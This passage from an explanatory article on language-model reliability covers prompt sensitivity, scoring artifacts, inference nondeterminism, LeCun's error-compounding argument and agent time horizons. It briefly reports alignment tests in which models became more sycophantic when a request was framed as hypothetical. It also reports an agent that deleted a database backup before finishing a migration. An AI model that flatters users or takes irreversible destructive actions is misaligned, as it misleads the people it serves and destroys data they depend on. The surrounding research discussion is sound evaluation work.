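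There is no formula for choosing the wordings, but Kishore advises fixing the content of the task first, then varying only things that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before testing begins. Six to ten versions is reasonable. The measured sensitivity will be too low if the versions are nearly identical and too high if some of them change the task.

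Even in a careful design, it can be hard to tell a harmless paraphrase from a slightly different task. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet. Its sensitivity test uses five rewordings with ten responses to each, and compares the models' ranking and the average change in their scores. One rewording adds that the creature "evolved" on the planet and another drops the instruction to imagine it, and either change might alter the task slightly.

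Messing found a clearer case on MMLU. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were so long that the program cut them off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt because it didn't ask for the same form of answer as the others. Keeping it and marking the unfinished responses wrong would have raised the share of the error due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

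## Why equivalent wordings get different answers

When a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another that looks equivalent, there are four likely explanations. The scoring program may have marked a right answer wrong because its format was unexpected. The rewording may have changed what the question asks. The question may have no settled answer, so little favors one reply over another. Or the model may depend on the surface wording, which is what people usually mean by prompt sensitivity. Only the last is clearly a weakness of the model, and several of these explanations can apply to the same set of results.

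### Right answers marked wrong

Scoring alone can make a model appear sensitive to wording, as Messing's excluded MMLU prompt shows. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the published sensitivity arises in a similar way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and sampling switched off. They scored the replies first by conventional methods, then by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the question and asking it to judge whether the reply matched the reference answer.

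Conventional scoring methods can go wrong in two ways. On multiple-choice tests, many scoring programs record the option to which the model gives the highest probability at the point where an answer should begin, without checking a written reply. But one of the templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of "A" or "B" at that point is a poor guide to its choice. On open-ended tests, programs often count the words that a reply shares with the reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the reply "Fifty years" therefore gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

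With conventional scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. For an older model, Llama 2 7B, using the judge lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%, so the improvement isn't just due to newer models being more robust.

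The table shows how well the models' rankings agreed across templates, measured by Spearman's correlation. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, conventional scoring | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same human mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
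| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH the judge made no difference, because the conventional program already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions. On GPQA the rankings agreed only moderately, even when the judge scored the answers.

Hua and colleagues take the human marks as further evidence that templates hardly matter, but the marks support this only for average scores, not for individual questions. Across all six benchmarks, annotators marked the answers to 27% of questions right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 48% on GPQA, where the annotators agreed closely with one another, so marking errors can't explain most of it. Gemma 2 9B, whose GPQA answers they marked, was probably guessing on many of these graduate-level questions. On MATH, the templates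 also came with different worked examples, which may have caused some of the changes.

Vague prompts make scoring problems worse. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts for each task with ten that gave an instruction and listed the permitted answers. A minimal prompt for classifying film reviews may contain little more than the review, which a model will tend to continue rather than classify. With minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the permitted answers probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, and picking the largest of these is close to picking at random. On multiple-choice tests, the spread averaged 2–3% with instructions and 20–30% without them.

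Scoring was only part of the problem. Pecher and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate when the prompt was minimal, so minimal prompts affected how the model processed the question as well as its output.

Similar doubts apply to some large paraphrasing studies. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that paraphrasing six multiple-choice benchmarks lowered the scores of 34 models but left their ranking fairly stable. They took the most probable next token as the answer. Four of the models, ranging in size from Bloom 560M to Falcon 7B, have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks to two decimal places. Most likely each of them gave the same option number for nearly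 every question, in which case their scores don't measure the effect of paraphrasing.

The strongest evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain these differences comes from free-form answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models with sampling switched off, and treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. But on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across all wordings, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's majority-vote accuracy was within half a point of its original accuracy, yet the result changed on 16.5% of the questions.

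The factual tests counted "not attempted" as a separate result, so not all of these changes are between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions. It answered 9.1% correctly with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so at least 5.9% of the questions must have moved between a wrong answer and no attempt.

A model that judges answers can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models two equivalent judging prompts and asked which of two replies was better. GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Comparing a reply with a reference answer is easier, and Hua and colleagues found close agreement between their judge and people. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge was 2 points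 when it judged itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

### Rewordings that change the question

Faghih and colleagues took unusual care to ensure that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, then checked that each asked for exactly the same information as the original. The researchers kept a pair only if a second model also judged that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92–98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

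Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can matter when each question has several. If 5% were faulty, about 23% of sets of five would contain at least one, which could produce conflicting answers even if the model made no mistakes. Faulty paraphrases may explain the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. All 13 models, weak and strong, had an average accuracy 3.3 to 6.4 points below their original score. Majority voting recovered most of the loss for most models, as it would if an occasional paraphrase had garbled a problem. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on average but scored 93.6% by majority vote. Scattered mistakes by the models could produce similar figures, so these results don't establish that the paraphrases were faulty.

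Faulty paraphrases explain the pattern on TruthfulQA less well. Five models scored higher on average across the wordings than on the original, and eight scored lower. Garbling a question would rarely help a model answer it, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to account for the five higher scores. Brittlebench's own check found almost no loss of necessary information, so changed meaning is also unlikely to explain most of its results.

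Rewording can also make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases hurt performance so little in their test partly because a model that paraphrases a question may put it into standard language that other models handle well. A test that uses only such paraphrases could therefore make a model look more robust than it would be with real users.

### Questions without a settled answer

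When a model finds two replies almost equally probable, a trivial change to the prompt can switch its answer. This should happen more often on questions of opinion, where no fact favors either reply. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary et al., 2026) tested this idea on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It used three sets of questions with right answers and three about values or politics, including the World Values Survey. The models ran with sampling off and had to choose a labeled option every time.

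The study measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that got the most common answer to a question. Consistency averaged 0.849 on objective questions and 0.787 on opinion questions. The gap between the two depended heavily on what had changed in the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
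| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Averaged over the last four rows, where only the wording or spelling changes, consistency is 0.939 for objective questions and 0.917 for opinions. The lack of a settled answer therefore makes models only slightly more sensitive to wording. It has a much larger effect when the layout or the order of the options changes.

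The figures for option order are the least reliable. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through the shuffling "when one exists", but opinion questions have no correct answer. If the program compared letters rather than the options they labeled, a model that always chose the same opinion would have looked inconsistent whenever that opinion moved to another letter.

A model can give stable answers to opinion questions without having a considered view. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". A model that always chose "Neither" would get a perfect score for stability. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive. Alhetelah and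 Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning methods matter more than size, though a comparison of five models that differ in many ways can't really separate these causes.

Small differences in wording may also affect whether a model looks safe in alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as dishonesty or manipulation. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days rewording three such tests, covering honesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reworded seven base prompts in 26 ways and tried them on 14 models. The team warned that the data were noisy, with inconsistent results for almost every test, model and type of rewording. They found no clear sign that more capable models were less affected or that deeper changes had larger effects.

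The results are noisy partly because each reworded prompt ran only four times per model. For a yes-or-no score, the standard error of an average over four runs can be as high as 25 percentage points. Still, on the sycophancy test, results for nearly all the models varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models. But a hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so even this result may partly reflect a change in meaning. These findings are a good reason to vary the wording of alignment tests, but they don't reliably show how much the wording matters.

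A model's probabilities can be just as evenly split on factual questions. If it gives the right answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, greedy decoding will always return the right answer, but a slight shift toward the wrong one will switch the result. At 90% and 10%, the odds between the two would have to change ninefold before the answer switched.

### How wording reaches the answer

A language model computes its answer from the specific tokens of the prompt, without first converting them into a pure statement of their meaning. Each token becomes a list of numbers, or vector, which the model's layers repeatedly update using the vectors of earlier tokens. The resulting vectors are the model's hidden states, and the one at the final position determines the probabilities of the next token. Different tokens produce different hidden states and therefore usually different probabilities.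 Training can bring the hidden states for two equivalent wordings closer together, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that they will match. A different first token in the answer can also change the tokens that follow.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyze this with a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating how much a function changes after a small step. The function here is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular next token *y*, such as the letter of the correct option. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and write π(*y* | *h*) for the probability of *y* given the state *h*. The first-order approximation is

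$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

The ∇ term is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. Multiplying each rate by the change in that number and adding the results gives an estimate of how much the rewording changes the log probability.

Some of the changes may cancel. A general result about vectors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives the largest effect possible if they all push in the same direction:

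$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The limit implies that rewording can have only a small effect if the hidden states are close together or the output responds weakly to the difference between them. It applies only to the approximation, because the exact change includes further terms that Liu and Chu drop.

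Liu and Chu then measured both factors in 11 small models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product of the two from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which the hidden states of pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which allows large differences in output.

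The comparison with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled each of the classifier's vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is only possible between unscaled vectors, and hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance even if their directions stayed equally close. A better test of dispersal would compare the distance between equivalent prompts with the distance between prompts with different meanings.

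Liu and Chu also ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73, or about twofold, at three quarters. This confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording. The result is expected, because a replacement near the end leaves few layers in which the two computations can diverge.

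The analysis helps explain why some changes do more harm than others. In most of the tests, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, then paraphrases. A typing error can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Brittlebench's accuracy results followed a similar pattern.

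The upper limit does not predict which questions a model will get wrong. A high limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't cause one, and even a large change may not alter the answer. Suppose rewording lowers the probability of option A from 40% to 4% and that of option B from 20% to 2%. The log probability of A has fallen by 2.3, but A is still twice as likely as B. Such a fall can easily happen when some prompts end with "Answer:" and others don't, as in Liu and Chu's templates, because without that cue the model may begin with a word like "The". This may also partly explain why the template accounted for more of the variation in the models' raw scores than the question did. The analysis therefore partly measures the same problem that causes errors in automatic scoring.

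The formula also doesn't explain why one wording leads to a right answer and another to a wrong one. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation, which is that models may handle facts less well when the wording is unlike their training text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the hidden states of ten models. They then altered the statements with typing errors, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained and tested probes on the altered versions. They estimated how unusual each version was from the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

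On the original statements from a simple true-or-false dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. Probe performance fell as the wording became less familiar, on every dataset and in every model family. It also fell on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so a correct benchmark answer doesn't guarantee that the underlying knowledge is robust to rewording. However, the probes are indirect evidence. Some alterations, such as heavy typing errors or poor translations, may have removed information, and a model might still use information that a probe fails to find.

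### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a scoring program marks a model right for answering "1932" to "In what year did the bridge open?" but marks it wrong when the question becomes "When did builders finish the bridge?" The evaluator should first read both replies in full. If the second reply is "It opened in the spring of '32", the program has probably failed to match "'32" to "1932", and the evaluator should fix the scoring before counting anything else.

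If the second reply is really "1930", someone who knows the bridge's history should answer both questions without seeing the model's replies. The builders may have finished in 1930, two years before the opening, which would make both replies right and mean that the wordings were not equivalent. If historians disagree about the date, the question has no settled answer, and the test can measure only whether the model is consistent.

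Suppose the opening date is certain, but the model still answers "1930" to the fair paraphrase "What year did the bridge open to traffic?" The evaluator should then run each version about 20 times with sampling on, because greedy decoding can hide how close two answers are in probability. If the model gives 1932 in 19 runs of the original and 6 of the paraphrase, the wording is almost certainly the cause. If the counts are 11 and 9, neither wording gets a consistent date, and the original difference may have been chance.

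If the difference persists, the evaluator can try ten more wordings. If only one or two fail, changing one feature at a time, such as a rare word or the order of the clauses, may show what causes the failure. If about half fail with no obvious pattern, the model has probably learned the date only weakly, and almost any change in wording could change the answer.

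## How generating one token at a time affects reliability

A date that a model has learned only weakly is a single uncertain choice in a short answer. In a longer answer, the model makes hundreds or thousands of choices, and each token becomes part of the input for the next one. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. For a text of tokens *x*₁ to *x_n*, it means that

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

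Each factor on the right depends on the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Rewording the prompt can therefore shift the probabilities of every token directly, and if it changes even one token, that change also shifts the probabilities of every token after it.

Suppose a model is about to solve a word problem and assigns slightly more probability to "Let" than to "First" as the opening word. After "Let" it will probably set up an equation, and after "First" it will probably try some small numbers. A trivial rewording of the prompt, or chance in sampling, could decide which method it uses. This path dependence does harm when one path leads to a mistake that the model doesn't correct, as when the small model in the earlier example mentioned Athens and still ended at Thessaloniki. If both methods reach the right answer, two runs can agree even though they have hardly a sentence in common.

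### Different texts at temperature zero

With greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The replies included 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

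That first split explains little of the variety. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so the 992 replies that still matched after that split must have diverged later. Two replies picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. Queens is part of New York City, so neither birthplace is wrong, and counting different texts exaggerates how often the facts differ.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the same multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. It also found that the order varies mostly for reasons other than the unpredictable finishing times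 of the chip's parallel processors, which many people assume are the cause.

The number of requests the server processes together, known as the batch size, varies with how busy the service is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the results. These differences are usually far too small to affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one scores higher. The model then generates the rest of the reply from a different input.

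Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this method.

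A commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so an evaluator who tries two wordings once each can't assume that the wording caused any difference in the answers. Removing this variation makes results repeatable, but rewording a prompt can still change the answer.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, used the dependence of each token on earlier ones to argue that language models can't be made reliable. He presented the argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023 and has repeated it since. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the correct tree, and that no later token can lead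 back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n = p^n$$

where *p* = 1 − *e* is the accuracy of each step. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Setting *pⁿ* equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length at which a model succeeds at that rate, *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
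|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

A model that is 99% accurate per token would write a paragraph without a mistake only about half the time, and a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the same formula. Each row of the table has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and ten times the length. Moving from 99% to 99.9% would add less than a point to the score on a benchmark of single steps, so progress might seem to have stalled. But halving a model's error rate doubles the length it can handle. It would complete 64 steps half the time at 98.9% accuracy, and 128 steps half the time at 99.5%.

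### Where the premises fail

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether real models meet its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. The formula also assumes that any token could make the answer wrong.

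Most tokens offer no real chance of error. Once a model has written "Charles" in answer to the question about *The Origin of Species*, "Darwin" is almost certain to follow, and the two versions of Feynman's birthplace were equally acceptable. If only 20 of the 500 tokens in an answer could make it wrong, and the model gets each of those right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time.

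Errors also tend to cluster, so the average error rate per token doesn't determine how often long answers succeed. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps overall, and each task has 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of the tasks will have none. But if they all fall on a tenth of the tasks, which the model doesn't understand and on which it gets 10% of steps wrong, slightly more than 90% of the tasks will have none.

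The assumption that matters most is that errors are permanent. A comment in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and reach the right answer. A model with two states shows how much difference this makes. At each step, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability *a*, and an answer that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability *b*. If *q_n* is the chance of being on track after *n* steps, then

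$$q_{n+1} = (1-a)\,q_n + b\,(1-q_n)$$

In the long run, errors and recoveries balance, and the probability of being on track, *q_n*, levels off. Setting *q_{n+1}* equal to *q_n* gives *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the chance of going wrong and *b* is the chance of recovering. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 10%, *q* is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%.

| Steps | On track, no repair | On track, 10% chance of repair per step |
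|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 91% |

The chance of repair matters as much as the chance of error. With a 1% chance of error per step, the long-run chance of being correct would be 50% if the chance of repair were also 1%, and 9% if it were 0.1%.

Some mistakes can't be undone, however. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it by reasoning more carefully afterwards. Suppose that one mistake in a hundred is of this kind and the rest have the same 10% chance of repair. The chance of having avoided a permanent mistake then halves about every 7,600 steps. This is the exponential decline LeCun described, but about 110 times slower than with no repair. This suggests that success on long tasks depends more on noticing mistakes early and keeping permanent ones rare than on avoiding every mistake.

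Miranda proposes testing this by measuring how success falls with length and checking whether the original formula or a two-state model fits better. Miranda expects the answer to depend on whether the system includes a checker such as Lean, which can reject an invalid step so that the model tries again. The proposal includes no results. A checker matters because self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information, such as the result of running a program, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

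### The effect of earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. If "apple" were worth 12 and "chair" −7, the right replies to "apple" and then "chair" would be 12 and 5. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, and the words determined each step, so a failure couldn't come from missing knowledge or poor planning.

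With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, much higher than the models' error rate on the first turn. But the first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the answer is just the value of the word. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though extra knowledge didn't help with the task.

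The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. This could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When none were wrong, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning because the model's output depends on its own earlier errors.

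Larger models stayed much more accurate as length increased. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. This is probably because pretraining rewards a model for continuing text in the way it has been going. That tendency makes worked examples useful in a prompt, but it can also lead a model to continue a run of wrong answers.

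Self-conditioning breaks LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't lower the chance of a correct answer under his formula. In that formula, a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and a model can't be influenced by its own mistakes before it makes one. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where recovery is possible. In the two-state model, it would make repair less likely the longer an answer stayed off track.

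Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each new turn more independently. The reasoning they read didn't refer back to previous answers, so the models seem to have avoided their earlier mistakes by ignoring them rather than finding and correcting them.

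Other remedies were less successful:

- Asking untrained models to reason step by step didn't prevent self-conditioning.
- Telling models to recheck the total on each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- A majority vote over several parallel answers gave only a small improvement.
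- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only because the latest total contains everything needed to continue. A programmer who forgot all but the last few changes to a project would soon get into trouble.

Reasoning had an even larger effect when the model had to add up many words in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to 99.81% accuracy per addition and GPT-5's to 99.99%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in the number of words.

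These results complicate LeCun's case. He also objects that a model performs a fixed amount of computation between input and output, but this is true only for each token. A model can write out intermediate results and use them in later computations, so a longer answer allows more computation. Each extra token therefore adds a chance of error but also lets the model work further on the problem. The models that went furthest still generate text one token at a time, so they improved without the redesign that LeCun considered necessary.

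The running total is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. To look for self-conditioning elsewhere, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. Roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one of these failures, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are only suggestive, because an agent can also repeat an action when it can't find a better one, even if its earlier failures didn't influence it.

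Models can fail in a related way when the user reveals the task gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance when they received the same instructions all at once or in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best results fell only slightly, and most of the loss came from much greater variation between attempts. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it as more information arrived.

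Here the early guess hurts performance because it becomes part of the input for every later turn. The running-total task had no missing details to guess, so the two experiments show different ways that earlier output can cause errors. In both cases, removing the earlier output may work better than asking the model to reconsider it. A user whose conversation has gone wrong can start a new one with all the requirements in a single message. The performance loss may have changed since 2025, particularly if newer models ask more questions before they begin.

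### Long tasks for agents

An agent's mistakes can change files, web pages or databases as well as its own text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents' failures change as tasks get longer in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight. Its length is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps repeating a failed search.

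One study lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. It collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, but the decline differed greatly between settings. A simulated robot could move one block reliably and fail completely when the task needed three moves in sequence, while web agents could remain robust at similar lengths, so no single error rate per step would fit both.

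The kinds of failure also changed, with poor planning and lost information becoming the dominant problems on longer tasks. In one database migration, the agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. This planning error was permanent, so a higher chance of repair later wouldn't have helped. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that longer tasks bring new demands, such as remembering a condition from the beginning, which short tasks never test. This is more specific than their own description of long tasks as a case of small errors compounding.

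A language model classified these failures, and human experts checked its classifications of only 40 attempts. Agreement between the experts and the model was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among the experts was 0.61. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact share of any one kind of failure.

Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can save a summary of the requirements so that the agent is less likely to lose information, run tests after each change to help it notice mistakes, or restore an earlier version of a file, which makes some otherwise permanent mistakes repairable.

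### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of how models handle long tasks is the time horizon. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, but it may not work for two hours itself. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original method was to run each model about eight times on each task and fit a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.

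Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

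These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that generating one token at a time must fail on long tasks. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. LeCun's formula would then require no more than one fatal mistake in about 144,000 tokens. The formula sets no lower limit on the error rate, so a supporter who accepts that number can't use the formula to predict failure at any particular length. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. His wider case also rests on the need to learn from images, video and other kinds of data, which time horizons on software tasks don't test.

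Horizons at different success rates provide a rough check on whether errors arrive at a constant rate. If they did, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore did worse on shorter tasks than a constant rate implies, given its 50% horizon. METR's curve also implies that GPT-5 would do better on longer tasks, succeeding on about 24% of nine-hour tasks instead of 6%, although that figure depends partly on the curve's shape. We would expect this pattern if tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so that the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

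Human time is also an imperfect count of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 25-minute figure falls in the range where a small change in ability changes the horizon a lot, so the check against a constant rate is only rough.

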